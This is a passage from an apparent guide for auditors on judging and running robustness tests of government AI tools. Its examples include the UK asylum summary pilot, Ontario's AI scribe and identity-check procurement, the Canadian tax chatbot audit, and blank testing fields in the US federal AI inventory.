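The British Home Office has tried out a tool much like the invented agency's. Asylum decision-makers interview applicants and then work from transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, which the tool summarises using a language model. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024, in two decision-making units that were available to take part. The first pilot had 60 decision-makers with the tool and 15 without it, and the second had 45 with it and 15 without. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

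Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead as normal. The evaluation doesn't separate inventions from omissions. Decision-makers who had a summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary. Reviewers who sampled the decisions upheld a similar proportion with and without summaries, and none of the faults they found related to the tool.

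This is unusually useful evidence for a government pilot. The department published an error rate, used a comparison group and kept the faulty summaries away from real asylum cases. But because decision-makers never received the 9% of summaries with errors, the finding that the tool didn't affect the quality of decisions comes only from cases in which specialists had already approved the summary. In full use, without the specialists, about one summary in eleven would reach a decision-maker with an error, and the pilot didn't measure how many of those errors the decision-maker would catch.

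The department looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Interviews are a weak test, because people who rely too much on a tool may not notice that they do. The estimates of time saved came from the participants' own logs. Only 26 people answered the first survey, so the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were about six people. Some users complained that the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

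In 2026, ministers were still relying on this evaluation. When a member of parliament asked how the department makes sure that caseworkers don't receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries, the minister Alex Norris first cited the "human in the loop" principle, under which the tool cannot decide a claim. The answer appears in *Asylum* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions. Another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, repeats the 9% figure and adds that the department is not yet using the summary tool operationally.

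A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law website, explains that human review may not be enough because the tool writes new text for the decision-maker to consider and doesn't merely index the transcript. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies the underlying model as ChatGPT-4, which is several generations old. If the department launches the tool with a current model, the 9% figure will be out of date, and the new figure could be higher or lower.

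### Why staff miss errors

When asked about a tool's errors, agencies often say that staff check everything. Whether staff catch the errors needs to be tested, since people tend to accept automated advice too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of mistake that result. People follow wrong advice, as when an investigator pursues a nonexistent bank account listed in the summary. They also miss problems that the tool didn't flag, as when the investigator never looks for the letter on page 61.

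Medical researchers have measured most carefully how wrong AI suggestions affect the people reviewing them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

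Training doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health workers in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. It also reports that people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to check, as with a summary of 80 scanned pages.

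The experiment closest to the agency's situation tested whether doctors would correct AI-written drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply, and planted errors in four of the replies. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately, according to Epocrates. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, which is a good reason not to accept staff confidence as evidence that review works.

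The laboratory results may overstate the problem for professionals who have real patients and their usual sources of information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help in a real clinical service. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught. Errors were also far more common in the experiments (12 in 40 suggestions, or 4 in 18 drafts) than in most services, and it is hard to know whether staff would check more or less carefully when errors are rare. Results from doctors may not hold for benefits investigators, but their agency can test how they perform.

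### The seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, someone places known errors among ordinary outputs and counts how many the staff catch. The agency might plant two a week among the 40 or so summaries that investigators read, and would then need 20 weeks to plant 40 errors. It could finish in a few days by using a special batch of closed claims, but investigators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

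The errors planted to test staff review should copy mistakes that the tool makes, in about the same proportions. An obvious error, such as a summary that gives a claimant's age as 340, tests very little. A supervisor who holds the list of errors must correct every affected case before any decision takes effect, so that the test harms nobody. The agency should tell investigators in advance that it runs such tests and won't discipline anyone over the results, but it shouldn't tell them when the errors will appear.

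Suppose the investigators catch 26 of the 40 errors, or 65%. The agency's minimum was 90%, or 36 errors. With only 40 errors in the test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%, but that whole range is below 90%, so the result is a clear failure.

The number of wrong summaries that get past staff each year is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of summaries, *e* the share with an error and *c* the share of errors that staff catch. The tool writes 40,000 summaries a year. If 5% are wrong, officials rely on every summary at some point, and they catch 65% of errors, as the investigators do, then 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.35 = 700 errors a year pass. About 35 of those are in the 2,000 flagged claims. The others matter when, for example, an official uses a summary to answer a claimant's telephone call. Halving the tool's error rate would halve the 700, and so would raising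 the catch rate from 65% to 82.5%, so managers can compare the cost of each.

The breakdown by type of error may matter more than the total. Suppose investigators caught 17 of 20 planted inventions and 9 of 20 planted omissions. If four in five of the tool's real errors are omissions, about 940 errors pass each year instead of 700. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, explains that omissions may be so hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing, whereas an invention is there on the page.

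The test should also count how often investigators change a statement that was right. It should include a few investigators who work from the file alone, because people also miss things in 80-page files. If they overlook a fifth of the important facts, a tool with a 5% error rate may still be an improvement.

### When staff review does work

Review can be very effective. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because a clinician who was in the room already knows what the note should contain. An investigator who reads a summary before the file doesn't have that knowledge.

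One way to reduce over-reliance is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which worked in research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. At the agency, an investigator could read the claim form and the reason for the flag, then write down what she needs to know before opening the summary.

Checking must also be easy compared with doing the whole task. According to the same survey of research, explanations from an AI system can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the output easy to verify. A link from each statement to its source page makes verification easy, and the Home Office's users missed having such links. Links can't reveal an omission, though, because there is no statement to click on. The tool could also list the documents in the file that the summary doesn't draw on, so that the investigator can see that it left out the letter on page 61.

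Warnings aimed at particular outputs seem to help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors, which makes this an extreme test. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. A traffic light that was wrongly green might also make an investigator less careful, so the agency would have to test the rating models as it would any other grader.

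These checks work only if staff have time for them. If a proper check of a summary takes 20 minutes, the 2,000 flagged claims need about 670 hours a year. If the business case assumed that investigators would read only the summary, those hours have already been assigned to other work. Staff under the same pressure also differ in how much they check. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who use AI to write their notes, 41% of these doctors corrected nearly all their AI-written notes and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer.

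An auditor can look for signs of real checking before anyone runs a seeded-error test. The case system probably logs which documents an investigator opened and for how long. If half the investigators close cases after opening only the summary, the agency can't count their review as a safeguard, whatever the procedure manual requires.

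## Judging the agency's tests and running your own

If the agency or its supplier produces a test report, the auditor has to decide how far it supports the robustness claim. No standard certificate settles this. NIST officials told the US audit office, GAO, that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because the services vary so much (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). But the auditor can ask the same seven questions about almost any test report. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the rest irrelevant.

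### Seven questions for a test report

1. Did the testers use the version that is now in service, with the same settings and cut-offs? If not, the auditor needs a reason to think the result still holds.
2. Did they test the use that the agency makes of the system? A supplier may have tested its summary tool on two-page letters to a housing association. An agency with 80-page benefit files learns little from that, however good the results.
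3. Do the test cases resemble the ones the service now receives? The auditor should find out which months they come from, who picked them and what the testers threw out. Testers who discard incomplete files before a test of missing data have discarded the cases that matter.
4. Are there enough cases, both in total and in each group of claimants that might fare worse than the rest?
5. Did someone fix the acceptance criterion before the first run? If the plan lists five measures and the report gives results for three, the auditor should ask for the other two.
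6. Was the tester independent of the people who gain from a pass? A supplier's engineers can do honest work, but somebody else should at least have marked a sample of the results again.
7. Did anyone follow up the failures? Staff at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. They told the supplier but kept no record of it, GAO found, and FEMA went on using that supplier for another 12 months.

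If a test used an out-of-date version of the system, the supplier can often rerun it in an afternoon. Fixing a test whose cases came from the wrong kind of claimant is harder, because someone has to collect new cases.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of the cases it meets. A case picked at random then has a 1 − *p* chance of coming out clean, and *n* such cases all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that they cannot rule out, which is called the 95% upper limit:

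upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 clean cases, the limit is 3.0%. For 298 it is still a hair above 1%, and for 299 it is just below, so it takes 299 clean cases to support a claim that fewer than 1% of cases fail. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer without a calculator.) Each failure raises the number of cases required:

| Failure rate to support | Cases, if none fail | Cases, if one fails | Cases, if two fail |
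|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The invented benefits agency allows at most 2% of summaries to omit an important fact. If it tests 200 files and finds one omission, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the upper limit for one failure in 200 is about 2.3%. That is just above 2%, so the test is too small to show whether the tool meets the agency's requirement, although the supplier will say that it passed easily.

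A good system can also fail a small test. A tool that omits something in only 1% of summaries, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of getting through 149 files without a failure. An agency that trusts its tool should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If it plans for 149 files and finds an omission in file 120, it can't extend the test to 236 in the hope of finding no more, because the figures in the table hold only if the tester fixed the number of cases in advance.

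The formula assumes that the cases are independent and representative. If a tester makes 30 altered copies of each of ten claims, and the copies of a claim tend to pass or fail together, the 300 results give little more information than ten independent results would. If the cases come from one quiet month or one office, the limit applies only to that month or office. The formula also assumes that the markers notice every failure. If the marker is a grading model that finds only 12 of every 20 omissions, like the one in the earlier example, an apparent limit of 1% is really about 1.7%.

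### Ontario's identity checks

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows what happens when officials don't put such questions to a supplier. Only two parts of the audit concern test evidence. The auditors based both sets of findings on documents and didn't need access to any model's weights.

A planned service will let residents prove their identity online before they use government services, which may later include social assistance. The user takes a live video, smiling or turning their head to show that they are a real person, and a facial recognition system compares their face with their identity document. Ontario's AI directive requires ministries to choose systems that have been tested with a wide range of users.

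The ministry had two test reports from the supplier, dated November 2022 and February 2023. The earlier report covered 214 people, a group the supplier described as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent the Canadian population. The later report covered a test of whether the system could detect attempts to fool it, and the participants were aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The ministry did not challenge these gaps. At the time of the audit, it had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch.

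Even if the system had made no mistakes with the 214 people, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.4%, or 14,000 people per million users. If 20 of the 214 belonged to a particular ethnic group, the limit for that group would be 14%, or about one person in seven. A system that wrongly rejected one in ten members of the group would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. The test of attempted deception had no cases for people aged 31 to 50 or over 70, so it sets no limit for them.

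An auditor should therefore ask for the number of cases in each group. A total of 214 might be enough to support a claim that fewer than 2% of all users fail, but the directive was about groups that might fare worse, and 20 cases from a group are too few to settle whether it does. Given the age of the reports, by November 2025 the ministry also needed to know whether the supplier had changed the product.

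The ministry agreed to validate suppliers' tests in future. It says it has since planned a gradual launch with more diverse test users, and that people will be able to prove their identity in person instead. The Auditor General has not yet checked this. A staffed counter would make a wrong rejection much less harmful, but someone would still have to count the rejections to find out who has to use it.

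### Ontario's note-taking systems

The other part concerns AI scribes, which record a conversation between a health worker and a patient and write a structured medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, approved 20 suppliers that health workers can buy these systems from. To test accuracy, it sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings.

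All 20 approved systems made errors:

| Error | Approved systems that made it |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one recording | 17 of 20 |
| Missed all or some of those details in both recordings | 6 of 20 |

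These figures count systems, so they don't mean that 60% of notes contain the wrong drug. Two recordings are far too few to estimate how often any one system goes wrong. If a system gets the drug wrong in one appointment out of ten, it has an 81% chance of avoiding that mistake in both recordings, and even a clean result on both would leave an upper limit of 78% on its error rate. Combining the results for 20 systems doesn't help much, because they all worked from the same two conversations, which may have been unusually hard or easy. The test did establish that each of these products could make a serious error in an ordinary-looking appointment, which was reason enough to test further before approving them.

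Supply Ontario approved them anyway because its scoring rules allowed it. Accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, or 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any single criterion, so a bidder with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have scored 407.

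The Auditor General recommended giving these criteria more weight and setting a minimum mark for each. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum marks but refused to change the weights, which it considers appropriate when the mandatory requirements at the earlier stage are also counted. The minimum marks are more important, because bidders needed 70% of the points to pass, so one that scored zero for accuracy could pass even if accuracy were worth a quarter of the score.

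The government's main reply was that people check the notes. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, the minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, said practitioners will always review them before making a decision, and that the errors had arisen only in testing. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* quotes him saying that doctors "make any final decisions" on prescriptions. He also said the tools save the doctors who use them several hours a week. Auditor General Shelley Spence answered that the tools are in use, and that she had asked her own doctor to check the transcript of her visit.

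Errors found in testing are evidence about a product, particularly when the buyer approves it without requiring a retest. The point about review is stronger, because a doctor who was in the room knows what the patient said. In *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Glauser (2026) interviewed Nihal Haque, a geriatrician whose AI scribe recorded that a patient who had two drinks a week didn't drink at all. Haque corrected the error at once.

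But nobody had measured how often doctors catch such errors. Guidelines required doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into making confirmation compulsory. A seeded-error test would be better evidence, because even a signed confirmation would show only that the doctor clicked a button. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. That seems right, but the audit found weaknesses in both the procurement and the review.

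Henry Li, an emergency physician whom Glauser also interviewed, objects that the tests date from 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. The version tested does matter, and the old results can't show whether today's scribes still get drugs wrong. Supply Ontario could find out by testing the current versions on new recordings, preferably a few hundred, with different accents, background noise and complaints.

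### What a supplier's word is worth

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, two family doctors who use scribes and study health technology argue that Supply Ontario's reliance on suppliers' statements about themselves is more worrying than the invented content.

For security and privacy, 11 of the 20 approved suppliers submitted no outside audit report or security certificate, and five submitted no assessment of threats and privacy risks. All of them declared they had the documents. On bias, Supply Ontario asked bidders to describe their processes but did not ask for test results. It accepted their word that they kept patients' data in Canada.

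The accuracy test also depended on trusting the suppliers. They took the two recordings away, generated the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors found no live demonstration that would have ruled out repeated attempts. If a scribe leaves out an important detail in half its runs on a recording, a supplier who runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one note that includes the detail, and can truthfully sign that nobody edited it.

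A signed statement has some value because a supplier who signs a false one may lose the contract, but it shows only what the supplier was willing to sign. Healthy Debate mentions that journalists caught one of the approved suppliers using testimonials from doctors who did not exist. Outside certificates are better evidence, but only for what they cover. ISO 27001, which only some of the scribe suppliers held, covers information security, so a company can meet it in full and still sell a product that writes down the wrong drug.

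An auditor who has only the supplier's summary of the test results should ask for the output of every run, including abandoned ones, and the log showing which version was tested. The auditor can then choose ten cases and watch the supplier rerun them. If the supplier objects that its methods are a trade secret, the auditor can point out that the agency's own claims and the scores they received are not.

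### Marking the agency's results again

An agency's own test results need the same scrutiny, and the easiest check is to mark a sample of them again. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) did this for the national tax agency's telephone lines. People answered those calls, but the method would work just as well for AI summaries.

The tax agency's evaluators reviewed more than 132,000 recorded calls in 2024–25. The agency had been reporting accuracy and quality rates above 87%. The auditors took 51 of these evaluations and listened to the calls themselves. For business taxes, the evaluators had rated every call in the sample accurate and complete. The auditors agreed that 90% were accurate, but found only 50% complete. In one call, an evaluator had checked a single answer and marked the call accurate, although the other answers were wrong. When evaluators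 found a mistake, nobody corrected the information given to the caller.

The percentages are rough because they come from only 51 evaluations across three subjects, but they still show that a large number of cases cannot make up for poor marking. If evaluators overlook incomplete answers, 132,000 reviews will give a very precise figure that is too high. The US has had a similar problem. In *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found the data on the IRS's chatbots too unreliable to establish whether they work well.

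### Four ways to run a limited test

When there is no report, or the report fails the seven questions, the auditor can run a small test. The test should cover one or two robustness claims, with limits the agency has agreed to, and should never put a real claimant's payment at risk. The possible methods depend mostly on the auditor's access.

Replay is usually the best choice for a scoring model. The auditor uses a copy of the service to run the current version on closed cases whose correct outcome is known. The auditor should first replay about 50 claims from last month and compare the scores with those in the live log. If they differ, the copy is not the system that the agency uses, and there is no point in testing it further.

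The auditor then has to restore each claim file to what it contained on the day the claim arrived. The file of the cleaner with two jobs may now contain a note confirming the second job, which would make the test easier than real use. The auditor also has to remove any claims that the supplier used for training.

Replaying closed investigations can't reveal the errors that the model missed, so officials would also have to check a random sample of the 38,000 claims it did not flag. At half an hour each, 300 checks would take 150 hours. If officials found errors in 27 of the 300, or 9%, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 13%, or between 2,300 and 4,900 missed errors a year. That range is wide, but it would be the agency's first estimate of how many errors the model misses.

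The auditor can run a perturbation test on altered copies of closed claims. The sample can be large because the model scores a claim almost instantly. The agency's limit allows small data differences to make at most 0.25% of claims change sides, and supporting that figure takes 1,197 altered claims with no change of side. A summary tool is slower to test because someone has to read what it writes. Thirty altered files with no omissions would support only the conclusion that the omission rate is below 10%. A test that small may still be worthwhile if the auditor suspects a serious defect, such as the tool ignoring upside-down pages.

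An auditor can also send queries to the live service, as an ordinary user would. This method suits a public chatbot and needs no help from the supplier. It is riskier at a benefits agency, where an invented claim would take up an investigator's time and might break the law, so the auditor should use marked dummy claims that a senior manager has approved. Before sending each query, the auditor writes down the correct answer and the rule behind it. The auditor then sends the query several times and keeps the exact wording, the date and every reply in full.

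If the auditor cannot get at the system in any of these ways, the supplier can run evaluation data that the auditor provides, an alternative that the American rules accept when an agency lacks access to the code. American guidance on buying AI, which GAO summarises, states that data for independent evaluations should be out of the supplier's reach and as similar as possible to live data. The two aims conflict here, because the supplier must receive the cases to run them. A few precautions help:

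- The auditor withholds the correct outcomes and sends the cases shortly before the run, which someone from the audit team watches.
- A few dozen of the cases are ones that the live service has already scored, so that a different version will give itself away.
- The supplier returns the output for every case, and the auditor does not use the same cases again.

The contract may not require the supplier to help with testing. FEMA officials who bought a generative AI tool for disaster planning under an existing contract told GAO that the contract's terms did not let them require testing after the award. An auditor should check the contract for this gap before planning a test that depends on the supplier's cooperation.

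### Six questions for a tax chatbot

The Canadian auditors also tested Charlie, a chatbot on the tax agency's website that gives general information about taxes and benefits. They asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. It answered two correctly. Other AI tools publicly available online answered five of the six correctly.

Charlie answered two out of six questions correctly, or 33%, but the exact 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 4% to 78%. The test is too small to show that the chatbot "is right a third of the time", because the result is also consistent with it being almost always wrong or right three times in four. The interval for five out of six runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The two intervals overlap widely, so six questions are weak evidence that Charlie is less accurate than the public tools.

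Six questions were still enough to cast serious doubt on any claim that Charlie was highly accurate on questions like these. If it answered 90% of such questions correctly, it would get two or fewer out of six right only about once in 800 attempts. Six questions could not have confirmed such a claim, though, because even six correct answers would have supported only an accuracy above 61%. A small test is most useful to an auditor who suspects that a strong claim is false.

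All of these calculations treat the six questions as a random draw from what taxpayers ask, whereas the auditors chose them. The same audit shows how much the choice can matter. The auditors telephoned the agency 167 times with general tax questions, and they also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public:

| Subject | Accurate answers to the auditors' own calls | Accurate answers to general questions in recorded calls | Accurate answers about callers' accounts in recorded calls |
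|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Only about 20% of the calls that staff answer are general questions. The 17% therefore describes only the auditors' particular questions on individual taxes, and it would be wrong to apply it to all callers. The 50% is also weak, since it rests on only about ten calls, a fifth of the 51 recordings on individual taxes. An auditor who wants to know how a service treats typical users should draw cases from the log. Hand-picked questions are better for testing whether the service can handle a particular difficulty. The auditor should state which of these two purposes the test had.

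### Why the agency still has to test

The Canadian result was soon out of date. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's October briefing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency was about to extend its generative AI chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. The auditors' six questions can't show how the extended version performs. Public auditors return too rarely to keep up with such changes. The Ontario office, for example, follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five, and a supplier may replace a language model several times in between.

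A good result from an auditor also comes too late to inform the agency's decision. Even if a replay this month shows that the benefits agency's model works well, the agency held people's payments for years without knowing whether it did. The auditor will have tested perhaps two of the five robustness claims, under conditions that suited a short visit. If auditors designed the full set of tests, chose the limits and approved each new version, they would be judging their own work at the next audit.

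The agency, by contrast, sees every case and can test continuously. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers* reports that the tax agency put the new chatbot's accuracy at about 90% in tests before release, but said that confirming its live performance would require reviewing every interaction. A random sample would be enough. If staff carefully marked 400 randomly chosen conversations and found about 90% of the answers right, the agency would know the live figure to within about three percentage points. It could repeat this after each change to the chatbot.

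## What it shows when no test evidence can be found

The auditor has asked the benefits agency and its supplier for robustness tests, waited three weeks and received nothing. This may be a good reason to think that nobody tested the scoring model, but it is poor evidence of whether the model works, for example whether it would cope with a blank payroll feed.

### Six reasons for an empty folder

The auditor has to find out why the test evidence is missing before concluding anything. Each of the usual explanations requires a different request or interview.

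| Reason | What to ask | Answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested | Ask the project manager, the developer and the head of service separately who tested, on which claims, and what failed | Nobody can name a tester or a failure, and no budget or invoice mentions testing |
| Someone tested but kept no record | Ask for test cases, scripts and messages from the weeks before launch | People independently remember the same failures, and fragments survive |
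| The agency is withholding a record | Ask for the title, date and author of each document, and the legal ground for refusing it | The agency confirms that the document exists |
| The supplier has the record | Send the supplier a written request through the agency's contract manager | The supplier produces a report that the agency never requested |
| Testing is under way | Ask for the test plan, the date of the first run and the results so far | There is a plan with dates, and some cases already have results |
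| Testing is not yet due | Ask for the system's launch date and the rule, pilot certificate or waiver that the agency relies on | The exemption covers the way staff use the system today |

The most useful interview question is probably "what failed?" Someone who has tested a system can usually describe something that went wrong, such as a blank field that the model read as zero, while someone repeating a colleague's assurance can only report that it went well. Auditors can also check the code repository, because developers often keep automated tests beside the program, and the version history shows when they were added.

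Real cases can be a mixture. *Algoritmes getoetst*, a 2022 audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined nine government algorithms. One sorted businesses' applications for a pandemic subsidy. The agency that ran it had used its experience to improve later versions, but had no analysis of the differences between what firms applied for and what they received, so it could not show whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications. Another checked the quality of passport photographs. A supplier had developed and managed it under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm, so the government office that used it could not check whether the algorithm still worked.

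If an agency refuses to hand over a report, the report at least exists. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies withhold an entry from the public inventory of American federal AI systems where disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, but they must publish whatever details they can. They cannot withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of law. Auditors often have stronger rights of access than the public, so a reason that justifies keeping a report off a website may not justify withholding it from them.

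Dates matter for the last two explanations in the table. If the test plan is dated the day after the auditor's first letter, testing is under way, but the agency began holding people's payments before anyone had tested the system. If the contract required a test on delivery, a 2030 deadline under the EU's AI Act does not excuse its absence.

The reason can also differ between robustness claims. The supplier may have accuracy results for the scoring model, while nobody has tested what happens when the payroll feed is late. The auditor should therefore ask about each of the five claims separately.

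### What auditing standards require

An auditor needs evidence to report that an agency did not test its system. American public auditors follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). Under the evidence rules in GAO's *Requirements*, evidence must be appropriate, meaning relevant, valid and reliable, and there must be enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. An unanswered email would not persuade such a person that nobody had tested the model, but a search of the agency's files, a written reply from the supplier and three interviews in which nobody could name a tester probably would.

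Agencies sometimes offer a signed statement instead of a report. GAO says auditors who use information from officials should find out what those officials did to make sure it was reliable, and should judge how objective and credible any spoken evidence is. If the head of service signs a letter stating that the model "was thoroughly tested before launch", the auditor should ask what evidence of testing she saw. If she is relying on a remark by the supplier's account manager, the letter is no stronger as evidence than the remark. Under ISA 580, the international standard on written representations in financial audits, such statements are necessary evidence but never sufficient on their own.

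A signed statement that no test took place is worth much more, because the agency has little reason to invent it.

Assurances can also come from people close to the system. After the Dutch audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the departments' own chief information officers and privacy officers whether six algorithms with weaknesses could stay in use. The Court of Audit reports that their answers satisfied her for the time being. Several of the organisations that ran the algorithms did not fully accept the auditors' conclusions, so it would have been worth asking what each officer had examined.

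If the agency or supplier refuses access, the auditor can't count the refusal as a failed test. American standards require auditors to report significant constraints on their work, including denied access and excessive delays. In a financial audit, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about something important qualifies the opinion or, if the possible effects are widespread, declines to give one. The same applies to robustness. If a supplier blocks a replay, the auditor can't judge the model either way, though the supplier may also have broken its contract.

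### From "no records" to "not tested"

Missing test records are stronger evidence that an agency did not test when the agency is good at keeping and finding records. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the agency tested, and thinks an agency like this would produce the records of a real test 90% of the time. Of 100 such agencies, 50 tested, and 5 of those can't produce a record. The 50 that did not test have no records to produce. Of the 55 agencies without records, 5 tested, or about 9%.

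If agencies like this one produce their records only 40% of the time, 30 of the 50 that tested come up empty. The chance that an agency with an empty folder tested is then 30 in 80, or 37.5%. In general, with *q* for the prior chance that the agency tested and *r* for the chance that it would produce the records of a real test:

chance that it tested = *q*(1 − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *q*)

| Chance of testing, before the search | Chance after an empty search, if the agency produces 90% of records | Chance after an empty search, if it produces 40% |
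|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 9% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 29% | 71% |

An auditor might start at 80% if the contract made payment depend on an acceptance test and the agency paid, or at 20% if the project plan had no time for testing. In the bottom right cell of the table, the agency probably did test even though nobody can find proof, so a finding that "the agency did not test" would probably be false. A finding that the agency "could not produce evidence of a test" would be true in every cell.

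The auditor can estimate *r* by asking for ten comparable records that must once have existed, such as invoiced test reports for the agency's payment software. If the agency finds nine, it probably keeps good records, but with only ten requests, *r* could still be as low as about 55%. A 50% chance that the tests were run would then fall only to 31%.

Asking the supplier as well makes missing records much stronger evidence that no test took place. If a test did take place, and the agency would produce its records 40% of the time and the supplier 80% of the time, both would fail to produce them only 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). A 50% prior chance that the system was tested then falls to 11%, compared with 37.5% if only the agency is asked. This assumes that the two keep separate files and that neither is hiding anything. A supplier with bad results has a reason to say it found nothing, so the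 calculation is more reliable for lost records than for hidden ones.

### Blank fields in the American inventory

Probably the largest public record of missing test evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish what AI they use. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from their 2025 submissions, lists 3,611 systems from 41 agencies. The agencies designated 445 of these as high-impact, which means federal policy requires them to be tested before use. They reported testing as established for 45 and in progress for 82. For the other 318, or 71%, they reported nothing about testing.

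Under OMB's reporting rules, only fully deployed high-impact systems have to answer the questions about testing, and the 445 include pilots and systems still in development. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact systems, the most of any agency, and probably fewer than half of them were deployed. The 318 should therefore not be read as a count of untested systems making decisions about people.

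The blanks also look more like skipped questions than missing safeguards. The register covers eight safeguards, among them testing, staff training and a way to appeal, and each has either 317 or 318 blanks. If agencies had left blanks only for safeguards they lacked, the numbers should differ more, since training staff is much easier than setting up an appeal process. Agencies most likely skipped the whole block of questions for the same systems.

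*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems lacked some required information about safeguards. That figure excludes systems for which agencies didn't have to provide this information, but it counts a system as incomplete if the agency described its tests and left out the appeal process. The share of deployed systems with no information on testing could therefore be lower. The result is still poor, because agencies were required to provide the information for deployed systems.

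Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a news report based on questions to 28 agencies, describes what happened to the entries left blank.

| What happened | Example | What an auditor would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| The agency filled in the fields | Veterans Affairs completed nine fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact systems | When did the tests take place, and where are the results? |
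| The system left service | Veterans Affairs retired four deployed systems or moved them back to pre-deployment | Did a test fail, or was there no test? |
| The agency reclassified the system | Energy decided that two deployed systems were not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with one | Did the use change, or only the label? |
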